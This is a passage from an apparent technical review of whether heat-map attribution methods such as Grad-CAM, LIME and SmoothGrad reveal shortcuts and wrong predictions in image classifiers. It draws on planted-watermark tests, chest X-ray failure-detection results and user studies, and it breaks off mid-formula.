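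The averaging of gradients can't explain Grad-CAM's poor result, because a ResNet-34 is a pooled network. More likely causes are the coarse grid and the wide area that each cell draws on. A cell over the bird can pick up evidence from the watermark, and highlights can spill over the edges of a narrow stripe.

An engineer may notice the mark even when its share is low. In a LIME map with 60 superpixels of equal size, the marked one might have a weight of 0.3, while the other 59 have random weights that average 0.01 in absolute value. The marked superpixel's share is then 0.3 / 0.89, or 34%, yet it is by far the strongest region and the only one an engineer would notice. Zhou and colleagues' measure heavily penalises small errors spread over the whole picture, which matter less in practice than one large error in the wrong place.

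The other comparisons have less of this weakness because they test for a trend. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the mark, so the share should also rise. The share rose consistently only for SHAP with the watermark. For the other combinations of method and mark, the trend was slight or noisy.

The experimenters also varied how visible the marks were, for example by changing the height of the watermark's text from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave the watermark a larger share when it was easier to see. No other combination showed a consistent trend. Engineers need help most with marks they would not notice themselves, and none of the methods found these reliably.

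In another set of runs, Zhou and colleagues let the bird become informative again by raising r from 0.5 to 1. They used Shapley values, a rule from game theory, to work out how much credit the mark should keep. The rule averages what the mark adds to accuracy when the network has nothing else and what it adds when the network already has the bird. For a network with perfect accuracy, the mark's fair share is at least

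1.5 − r.

If 70% of the labels are still correct, for example, the mark should get at least 80% of the credit. SHAP followed the expected decline for the watermark, and plain gradients stayed within the range for pictures that had the watermark. The other marks showed no such pattern. This comparison assumes that Shapley values are the right definition of credit, and other definitions are possible.

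### When the evidence is a missing mark

Half of the test pictures in the random-label experiment had no watermark, which is why the networks classified them as negative. For these pictures, Zhou and colleagues counted a map as correct if it highlighted the place where the watermark would have been. The maps were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence.

The results suggest that the network predicts "negative" by default when the watermark is absent, so no particular region of the picture supports that prediction. LIME can hide a watermark and record how the probability changes, but it can't add one. An engineer who studies a picture wrongly classified as negative may therefore see highlights on the bird and conclude that the network confuses the two species, when the error comes from the missing watermark.

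Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a heat-map method before trusting it on a real classifier. Developers plant a mark in the images, train a network that has to use it, and check whether the heat maps highlight it. The image experiments by Zhou and colleagues test only this. They could not reveal false alarms, because every network relied on the mark. A more complete test would add the balanced training used by Clark and colleagues. Developers would train a second network with the same mark equally common in both classes and draw its heat maps with the same settings. If the two sets of maps look alike, the method cannot distinguish a shortcut from a harmless mark on this kind of image.

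Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, also compared maps between pairs of networks and found that some methods produced more false positives than others. Zhou and colleagues object to the benchmark's assumption that a network trained to recognise backgrounds must give weight to a foreground object that correlates with the label, since the network could classify perfectly from the background alone. To guarantee that a network uses a planted mark, experimenters also have to weaken the other evidence for the label.

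### Scrambled weights and random labels

A simpler experiment damages the network instead of the pictures. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version that randomises the layer nearest the output first and works back towards the image. Each step destroys more of what the network has learned, so the map should change noticeably.

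Some maps hardly changed as the network's weights were randomised. The textbook gives the example of a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, applied to a photograph of a bird. The bird's outline remained visible throughout, with more noise around it. A person shown that outline would probably think that the network had recognised the bird, even with random weights. Plain gradient maps changed a great deal. SmoothGrad's maps changed too, but ended up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector.

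In a second test, the researchers trained networks on random labels, so there was nothing meaningful to learn. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that, for a handwritten zero, many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of the digit, although the network did no better than guessing. Only two of the methods passed both tests fully. For some methods, numerical measures detected differences between the maps before and after randomisation that were hard to see by eye, so the choice of measure can affect whether a method passes.

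Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that fail these tests are unsuitable for debugging. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method is suitable, since Grad-CAM passes the weight test despite its false highlights.

LIME needs particular care because its shapes come from the segmentation, which doesn't involve the network. The network affects only which patches are chosen and how they are ranked. Even for a network with random weights, a LIME map consists of neat patches that follow the edges of objects, so their neatness is not evidence of what the network has learned.

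### Four kinds of planted fault

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four different faults and compared maps from 15 methods, including LIME but not Grad-CAM. They used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures, to measure how alike two maps looked.

For the first fault, the researchers pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests. The network then told empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, which showed that it could use the background. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that put all the weight on the background. LIME scored 0.59, and the other methods scored between 0.06 and 0.70. When the ideal was instead weighted by the map that the same method produced for the background without an animal, LIME scored 0.88 and all the methods scored at least 0.78.

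Adebayo and colleagues take these scores as evidence that the methods can reveal a misleading background. The second set is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly compares each method with its own output. A method that drew the edges of bamboo stems for any network could also score well.

Zhou and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They found that a network trained on these pictures did well with the animals alone, with the backgrounds alone and with both. The network therefore may not have relied only on the background, and a map that gave some weight to the animal might have been right. The two sources of evidence are also not fully separate, because an animal-shaped hole in the background reveals the animal's outline. The experiment still shows that LIME can highlight a background that a network can use, but it doesn't measure how often LIME gives false alarms.

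The second fault was wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures and compared the maps of mislabelled pictures with maps of the same pictures from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. The map of a dog picture looks much the same whether its label is right or wrong, because the dog is in the same place. This is consistent with the telescope images, where the experts had to re-examine the pictures to decide whether the label or the network was wrong.

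For the third fault, they replaced the weights of a VGG-16 layer by layer, much as in the 2018 tests. Guided backpropagation and several related methods, including one version of LRP, produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers had lost their learned weights. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so the sharp outlines in its maps may look normal even if an accident has reset the upper layers.

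The last fault was input of a kind the network had not been trained on. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the maps with those of a network trained on clothing. LIME's maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.72, but the rank correlation between their pixel values was −0.01 to 0.18. The maps looked partly alike, but their rankings of the pixels by importance were almost unrelated. An engineer who judges the maps by eye could therefore miss that a network was never trained on the kind of picture it is classifying.

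### A cause outside the picture

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no square, and the network frequently classified sheep as cows. A Grad-CAM map of one of these errors mainly highlighted the sheep. No map of the misclassified picture could show the square that caused the error, because the square was only in the training pictures.

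A single map is weak evidence of how Grad-CAM behaves in general, but the formula predicts the same result. Suppose a hypothetical network has one channel for the red square and one for the animal. The "sheep" weights are 2 for the square and 0.3 for the animal, and the "cow" weights are 0 and 0.5. If both channels average 1, a sheep with the square scores 2.3 for "sheep" and 0.5 for "cow". Without the square, the scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so the network classifies the image as "cow".

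The square's channel is now zero in every cell, so it adds nothing to either map. Both maps highlight the animal, and so does the difference between them. The maps are faithful, because the animal supplied all the evidence in the picture. But they don't show that the network had learned to rely on a red square, so an engineer might wrongly conclude that it needed more pictures of sheep that don't look like cows.

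An intervention test could reveal the cause, but only if the engineer thinks of adding a red square, since removing parts of the picture would never produce one. It would be better to look at Grad-CAM maps of the training pictures, where the square is visible and contributes to the score. Comparing errors with correct predictions, as advised, will miss the square if both come from a test set without it.

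Bacha and George instead trace the error back to the training data. For each training picture, they compute how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on that picture, and do the same for the test picture. The cosine similarity of the two gradients measures how far the changes point in the same direction:

S = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(training)),

where L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and the gradients are taken with respect to the weights. They then compute how S responds to each pixel of the training picture and draw the result as a heat map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures showed sheep with the square, and the map of the top one highlighted the square.

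They tested this method more systematically on small pictures of dogs, ships and cars, adding a coloured square to a varying share of the training pictures of dogs. As that share rose, the networks more often mistook ships with the square for dogs, and more of the strongest pixels in the training-picture maps fell inside the square. In this test the misclassified ship pictures contained the square, so a Grad-CAM map could in principle have shown it too, but the experiment did not compare the two methods.

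The cause of an error can also be spread across the whole picture. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of their animal pictures and lightened half of their vehicle pictures. The network's AUROC was 0.97 on test images with the same pattern and 0.64 on images where brightness no longer correlated with class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness. Grad-CAM and LIME do not score lightness separately, so this shortcut poses the same problem for them as the sepia-toned photographs.

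## Whether heat maps separate wrong predictions from right ones

A hospital that runs a classifier on new X-rays doesn't know which of its predictions are wrong. A heat map would help if a highlight in an odd place meant that the prediction for that X-ray was probably wrong. This warning has to work without the true label or a radiologist's outline of the disease. It also has to provide information beyond the decision margin, which requires no extra computation.

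Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps separate wrong predictions from right ones, using their DenseNet-121 and their vision transformer, ViT-B/16, both trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They ran the networks on 25,554 test images from NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each pair of an image and a finding as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the flagged findings were false positives, depending on the network and the hospital.

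### Turning a map into a warning score

An automatic warning needs a number, so the researchers summarised each map by its anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the map's positive total inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

If 64% of a heat map's total lies in a region covering 40% of the image, the enrichment is 0.64 / 0.40 = 1.6. A uniform map scores 1, and a map entirely inside that region would score 2.5. Without the division, images from a hospital that frames the chest more tightly would score higher even if the network behaved the same way. A segmentation program finds the lungs and heart, and the region extends slightly beyond them. On average, the region contained 99.0% of the pixels that radiologists had outlined at Stanford. A network that relied on a metal token in the corner of the image should get a low score.

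Chapagai and colleagues used the failure-detection AUROC to measure how well a score detects errors. This is the probability that a random correct decision has a higher score than a random wrong one. For example, if three correct flags have enrichments of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4, and two wrong flags have 1.7 and 1.5, the correct flag has the higher score in three of the six pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, which is chance level. A value below 0.5 means that wrong decisions tend to score higher. The AUROC for recognising a disease is a different measure, and it can be high even when nothing indicates which decisions are wrong.

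### Three hospitals

The table shows the results for the DenseNet's flagged findings, with Grad-CAM as the attribution method. The NIH row covers only half of the test patients because the researchers needed the other half to calibrate a combined score.

| Hospital | Flags | Share wrong | AUROC of enrichment | AUROC of decision margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 9,296 | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 480 | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 |
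| Hanoi | 1,160 | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At NIH and Stanford, enrichment did no better than guessing. In Hanoi it did better than guessing but worse than the margin. For the transformer, enrichment scored between 0.522 and 0.536 at the three sites, while the margin scored between 0.656 and 0.681.

Much of the Hanoi result probably comes from the mix of findings. The DenseNet flagged infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, on 195 Hanoi images, but only 58 images had it, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong. The infiltration flags had a median enrichment of 1.33, compared with 1.94 for flags of an enlarged heart. A low score therefore helped to pick out infiltration flags, but an engineer could already identify them by the name of the finding. When Chapagai and colleagues analysed each finding separately, the median AUROC of enrichment in Hanoi was only 0.53. Across all hospitals, enrichment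 beat chance in 3 of 20 combinations of finding and hospital, while the margin beat chance in 14.

LIME and SHAP did no better than Grad-CAM on samples of up to 500 images per hospital, so Grad-CAM's coarse grid doesn't explain the weak results. For the DenseNet, LIME's enrichment scored 0.496 at NIH and 0.600 in Hanoi, and SHAP's scored 0.454 and 0.556. At Stanford, LIME's scored 0.411, so the wrong flags there tended to have more plausible maps than the right ones. For the transformer, both methods scored between 0.470 and 0.544 at every hospital.

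### Adding the map to the confidence score

A weak score can still be useful if it catches errors that a better score misses. Chapagai and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic model that combined the margin with a second measure of confidence, how much the network's probability changes when the X-ray is mirrored. They fitted the model with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then applied both versions to the other half and to the other hospitals.

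Adding enrichment changed the DenseNet's AUROC for flagged findings by +0.002 at NIH, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. The transformer gained at most 0.005. The 95% confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. A gain of that size would put about one more pair in 90 in the right order.

The loss in Hanoi came from a change in the relation between enrichment and correctness. At NIH, among flags of equal confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the model gave enrichment a negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right. Chapagai and colleagues call this a reversal, but the evidence from NIH is weak, because the interval for enrichment alone ran from 0.468 to 0.502, which includes chance. The loss in Hanoi is better established, with an interval from −0.032 to −0.016. When the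 researchers refitted the model on labelled Hanoi images, enrichment got a positive weight, but the gain was only 0.009 and its interval included zero.

A hospital could use either confidence or enrichment to choose which half of the DenseNet's flags to keep. In Hanoi, keeping the half with the largest confidence margins reduced the share of wrong flags from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share from 63.6% to 64.8%. Selecting by confidence helped at every site, but it too is a modest safeguard, since 42% of the Hanoi flags it kept were still wrong.

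These results come from a preprint and depend on one way of summarising a map. Another summary might work better, such as one that compares the highlight with the part of the lung where a finding usually occurs. The NIH labels are also unreliable because a program extracted them from radiology reports, so some supposed false positives are probably real findings. These errors pull an AUROC towards 0.5. If 30% of the "wrong" flags were in fact right and looked like other correct flags, a true value of 0.618 would appear as 0.7 × 0.618 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.583. Label noise could therefore hide part of a useful signal at NIH, but it is a less likely explanation at Stanford, where panels of radiologists supplied the labels and enrichment still performed at chance. The study didn't test what radiologists would notice in the same maps.

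### Why a confident mistake can have a plausible map

A network confidently flags a finding when it detects strong evidence for it, and in a chest X-ray that evidence is usually in the chest. If the network mistakes a nipple shadow for a lung nodule, a faithful map highlights the shadow. Because the shadow lies over the lung, the enrichment is as high as it would be for a real nodule. The brightness of the raw map doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because in a pooled network its total gives the same information as the class score.

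The DenseNet's maps fit this account. Median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of flags scored below 1. The network nearly always used the chest, and its false positives came mostly from misreading it. Enrichment might detect errors better in a network that often relied on hospital tags, if it relied on them more when it was wrong.

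Two features can also occupy the same place. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares a classifier for big noses with one for pointy noses. Three gradient-based methods, none of them Grad-CAM or LIME, highlighted the same area of a face for both. The maps located the nose but did not show whether its size or its shape had affected the prediction. A radiologist faces the same problem when a map highlights a spot on the lung, because the map doesn't show which property of the spot led the network to predict disease.

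For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of correctly classified images. They found that 95% at least partly matched the expected region, and rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. The review included no misclassified images, so it can't show whether a plausible map makes a prediction more likely to be right. The clinicians also saw artefacts highlighted in 9% of the maps, so a rule that raised a warning for every map with a highlighted artefact would have given nine false alarms.

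### Missed findings

Enrichment separated wrong predictions from right ones better when the network had not flagged a finding, but in the opposite direction. Its AUROC for the DenseNet was 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi, so missed findings usually had more concentrated maps than correct negatives did. If a concentrated map were treated as the warning sign instead, the AUROCs would be 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779.

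Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the network's evidence came from the right place but was too weak to cross the threshold. The margin already detects near misses, with AUROCs of 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842. Adding enrichment to the model fitted at NIH raised the AUROC for missed findings by at most 0.002 for the DenseNet and 0.008 for the transformer.

Refitting the model on local labels produced larger gains. At Stanford, enrichment added 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi it added 0.024 for the DenseNet. This is the study's best evidence for using maps to detect errors, but the researchers added the analysis after their planned tests, so it needs confirmation. They also argue that labelled images are better used for confidence scores and for re-tuning thresholds, such as the one that had failed for edema at Stanford. Lowering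 a threshold corrects near misses directly.

Enrichment can't catch confident misses like those in the mammograms, where the Grad-CAM maps showed no relevant activation.

Chapagai and colleagues also cite more favourable studies by others. One combined explanation quality with confidence on a single dataset and reported marginal gains. Others used explanations to detect images unlike the training data. This is a different task from detecting errors, but it could help with mistakes such as the chinchilla that a network labelled a hamster.

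### Better localisation and agreement between methods

The outlines that Chapagai and colleagues used at Stanford come from an earlier benchmark by a team under Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, reports that the team compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten findings, and every method did worse. The team concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Maps might become reliable warnings once they locate disease more accurately.

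In the newer study, Grad-CAM's map peaked inside the outline for at most 57.5% of findings at Stanford, compared with a hit rate of 88.8% for radiologists. Grad-CAM's hit rate depended heavily on the finding. At NIH, the DenseNet's maps hit 96% of enlarged hearts, which fill much of the chest, but in Hanoi they hit only 5% of cases of pleural thickening, a change in the thin lining of the lungs.

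Other networks do much better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a hit rate of 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 lung scans. The overlap between the highlighted area and the radiologists' outlines averaged 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match.

Even a perfect hit rate wouldn't show whether heat maps can expose false positives. A false positive has no lesion to hit, so the hit rate excludes it. The network might highlight every real tumour correctly and highlight harmless scars just as neatly. Calculating a hit rate also requires an outline of the lesion, which nobody has drawn for a new patient.

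Whether a map looks suspicious can depend on the attribution method. For the DenseNet, the enrichments from Grad-CAM and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.79, depending on the hospital. LIME's correlation with the other two was between 0.06 and 0.45. A hospital using LIME would therefore question different predictions from one using Grad-CAM.

Disagreement between heat map methods might warn that a prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. A small comparison in *Development and validation of a deep learning model* gives it little support. The paper shows maps for five true positives and five false positives from a tuberculosis classifier, made with Grad-CAM and with XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image. The two methods generally marked similar regions, with occasional differences. Ten selected images can't settle the question,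 but they show that two methods can agree on a false positive.

### Influence outside the object

On everyday photographs, some evidence does link errors to the background. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) studied three versions of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. One was trained only on labelled images, while the other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained on unlabelled images.

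The researchers deleted each of an image's 196 patch tokens in turn and recorded how far the probability p of the true class fell:

influence(k) = p(all tokens) − p(all tokens except k).

Deleting a token leaves no grey patch in the picture, so this avoids LIME's problem of choosing a fill. They then compared the strongest token outside the object's bounding box with the strongest one inside:

maximum index = largest influence outside / largest influence inside.

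If the strongest outside token lowers the probability by 0.06 and the strongest inside token by 0.04, the index is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that the network depends on something other than the labelled object.

Kang and colleagues excluded images whose boxes covered nearly the whole picture, then compared 26,317 images that all three networks classified correctly with 12,458 that at least one network misclassified.

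| Network | Average index, all three correct | Average index, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The index was higher for the misclassified group in every network, but the two groups overlap a lot. Based on the published standard deviations, they differ by only about 0.15 to 0.5 of a standard deviation. A second index, which compares average influence instead of maximum influence, was higher for the misclassified group only in DINO.

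As in the hospitals, the relation depended on the mix of images. For objects that covered no more than 40 tokens, the supervised network's index was 0.88 for correctly classified images and 1.63 for misclassified ones. For objects of 121 to 160 tokens, the order reversed, with 0.51 for correctly classified images and 0.39 for misclassified ones. A warning based on the index would need a different rule for large objects.

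The index can't warn of errors on new images because it requires both the true class and a bounding box. It also describes evidence for the true class and doesn't show what raised the wrong class's score. If the true class has a very low probability, the index can be large even when the influences behind it are tiny. For example, influences of 0.004 outside the box and 0.002 inside give an index of 2, although neither token matters much. The misclassified group also includes images that a given network classified correctly but another got wrong.

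Correct predictions can also have a high index. Among the images that all three networks classified correctly, the classes with the highest average index were ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks recognise such tiny objects from their surroundings. Among misclassified images, the index was highest where confidence was below 25%, so it partly duplicates the information in the confidence score.

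The results don't carry over to Grad-CAM. When the researchers computed the maximum index from Grad-CAM maps, its correlation with the token-based version was only 0.10 to 0.33. On correctly classified images, deleting the 20 tokens that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the supervised network's confidence by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.20 for the 20 that the token method ranked highest. This comparison favours the token method because it chooses tokens by deleting them, but the gap still suggests that Grad-CAM misses some of what these transformers use.

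### A fault shared by many images

Kang and colleagues' index was more useful for finding patterns across images. They examined several hundred high-scoring photographs and found watermarks, inconsistent bounding boxes and people whose presence was correlated with a particular sport. An engineer can act on a watermark that recurs in a class even if the index is wrong about many individual photographs.

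Averaging over a group of images can reveal a difference that doesn't show in a single image. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width whose centres differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The failure-detection AUROC is then about 0.56, too low to judge one prediction. But with 400 images in each group, the difference between the two averages is 2.8 times its standard error, which would rarely arise by chance. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) uses this kind of comparison, showing average Integrated Gradients maps separately for correct and incorrect predictions on chest X-rays and synthetic images.

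The same fault can lie behind both right and wrong predictions, so seeing it in a heat map may not separate the two. The classifier that relied on a copyright tag used it to recognise horses as well as to misclassify a car. If the tag takes up as much of the map when the network is right as when it is wrong, its share of the map detects failures no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). The maps can still suggest that the network depends on the tag, and an intervention test can then confirm or refute this.

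Averaging over all findings can hide changes in the maps. For five of the six findings that Chapagai and colleagues could compare, the DenseNet's maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at NIH. When all findings were pooled, the difference almost vanished because the hospitals had different mixes of cases. Maps can also shift without the network becoming less accurate. In Hanoi, the maps for four of ten findings became less concentrated, yet the DenseNet's average AUROC for recognising disease rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because the labels there were cleaner.

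*Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin and Borgnia, 2021) gives further evidence that separate errors can have a common cause. Levin and Borgnia ranked a network's parameters, instead of image regions, by their responsibility for a known error. Adjusting a few of the highest-ranked parameters to correct one misclassified image also corrected others that the network had misclassified for similar reasons. The method needs a known error to start from, so it can't warn about a new prediction, but it can group known mistakes that the same change may fix.

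## Whether people find errors with the maps

Heat maps that show signs of a fault in a classifier help only if the person looking at them notices those signs. The best-known evidence that people do notice is an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues with LIME maps and a classifier that mistook huskies for wolves.

### Huskies in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained this classifier badly, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, with inputs from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

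The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no maps. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow, classified as a wolf, and a wolf without snow, classified as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

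Before seeing the maps, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

A net change of 13 students out of 27 is too large to put down to chance, but without a control group it's impossible to say how much of it the maps caused. The students also looked at the photographs a second time, and hearing the same questions again may have suggested that they had missed something. A group that looked again and answered the same questions without maps would have separated the effect of the maps from the effects of repetition.

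The cause was also unusually easy to see. Snow matched the prediction in all ten photographs, while the species matched it in only eight, so an attentive student could work out the rule without a map. Twelve students named snow without one, although every student also speculated about other patterns. In practice, few shortcuts fill so much of the picture or explain every error in such a small set.

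The students also didn't see maps of a classifier that ignored snow, so the husky experiment can't distinguish those who diagnosed the fault from those who simply believed the map. Someone who blames whatever a map highlights would have correctly blamed the snow, but would also have blamed the watermark in the 2026 experiment on cats and dogs, where the maps highlighted it even for networks that had not learned it as a shortcut.

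### Naming a class and rating two networks

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They mainly compared Guided Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, so the results aren't about the plain Grad-CAM map.

The first study in the Grad-CAM paper used PASCAL photographs that contained objects from exactly two classes. Each map was drawn for one class, and 43 workers were asked which of the two it showed, with nine answers collected per map. The workers named the right class in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50%, about 11 percentage points below the Guided Grad-CAM score. The low score for guided backpropagation is unsurprising, since its maps look nearly identical for different classes.

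In the second study, 54 workers compared a map from VGG-16 with one from AlexNet and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. VGG-16 was more accurate, with an average precision of 79.09% over all classes against AlexNet's 69.20%. The study used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could judge only by the maps. Their ratings favoured VGG-16 by an average of 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

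Most of the workers' preference for VGG-16 was already there without Grad-CAM, which added 0.27. Guided backpropagation produces much the same picture after a network's upper layers have lost their learned weights, so the workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps looked better. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it can't show whether better-looking maps generally come from more reliable networks.

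Neither task tested debugging, because participants in the first weren't asked whether a prediction was right, and the second contained no wrong predictions. An engineer who is debugging a network has to explain an error, and a map can show clearly which class it was made for without explaining the error. For example, VGG-16 labelled one image "airliner", and the "tiger cat" map of that image clearly marked the cat but didn't explain the wrong label.

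### A hospital tag that nobody mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people notice a shortcut when nobody has told them to look for one. They used plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation as attribution methods, but not Grad-CAM or LIME.

Researchers added an artefact to one class of the training images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Some networks sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, with the artefact on the pre-puberty images. Others graded arthritis in knee X-rays or recognised ten breeds of dog.

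To check that a network relied on the artefact, the researchers took images without it that the network had not assigned to the affected class c. They added the artefact and computed

score = share of these images that the network now assigns to c.

A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. This intervention test reveals the fault without a heat map, provided someone has thought of the artefact.

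The researchers then compared pairs of maps with the structural similarity index, as in their 2020 tests, and defined three measures:

| Measure | First map | Second map | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious network, image with the artefact | Ideal map that marks only the artefact | The map points to the artefact |
| Cause for concern | Spurious network, ordinary image | Normal network, ordinary image | Nothing in the map warns of the fault |
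| False alarm | Normal network, image with the artefact | Spurious network, image with the artefact | The normal network also seems to rely on the artefact |

SmoothGrad, the attribution method that they later gave to users, had these averages:

| Images | Artefact | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Tag | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Hands | Blur | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
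| Knees | Tag | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Knees | Blur | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Dogs | Tag | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Dogs | Blur | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that standard, the maps often pointed to a visible tag but hardly ever to the blur. They also produced false alarms. With plain gradients on dog pictures, the spurious network's maps had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal map of the tag, while the normal network's maps scored 0.76 even though that network did not use the tag.

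The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that maps of ordinary images do not reveal an unknown tag, but SmoothGrad's values of 0.33 to 0.41 mean that the two networks' maps looked rather different. Comparing two normal networks trained from different starting points would have shown whether such differences are routine. In any case, an engineer with only one network has no second map to compare.

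### Two hundred people, half of the groups forewarned

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge networks that recognised dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. Only one of the two groups, chosen at random, heard about possible artefacts.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps alongside the predictions. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a user-supplied concept, such as the tag, affects a class score. A third group saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

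| Shown with the predictions | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not heard about artefacts did not clearly reject the spurious network with any method. Among those who had heard about them, only the TCAV users clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV tests for the tag directly, but someone first has to think of the tag and collect images of it.

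SmoothGrad made people somewhat more cautious. Participants who didn't know about artefacts gave the spurious network a median rating of 4 without the maps and 3 with them, a difference the researchers mark as statistically significant. Their median for the normal network stayed at 4. The maps therefore had more effect than the paper's title suggests, although a rating in the middle of the scale might not keep a faulty network out of use. Warning participants about artefacts did not lower the SmoothGrad median any further.

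These ratings do not show whether a participant found the fault. A 3 from someone who thought the maps looked messy counts the same as a 3 from someone who spotted the tag. The husky experiment was better in this respect because evaluators checked what each student named as the cause.

Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers who suspect a visible artefact to take images that contain it and draw maps for the class it appears with in training. This may not be enough for LIME, whose superpixels can merge a small tag with its surroundings. In the researchers' side experiment with a different method, automatic segmentation isolated the tag effectively in only 25% of examples.

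### A computer reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the three measures are hard to interpret. They made two sets of artificial heat maps for networks trained to tell hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the planted artefact. The ideal maps marked the stripe when the network relied on it, and the others were random noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the other two measures, the scores differed by less than 0.01, so structural similarity barely distinguished the ideal maps from noise.

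They proposed replacing the human user with a second classifier that receives a heat map and predicts whether the network behind it relies on an artefact. If the two kinds of network produce different maps, this classifier can learn the difference. In theory its lowest possible average loss, measured in bits, is

loss = 1 − D(maps from normal networks, maps from spurious networks),

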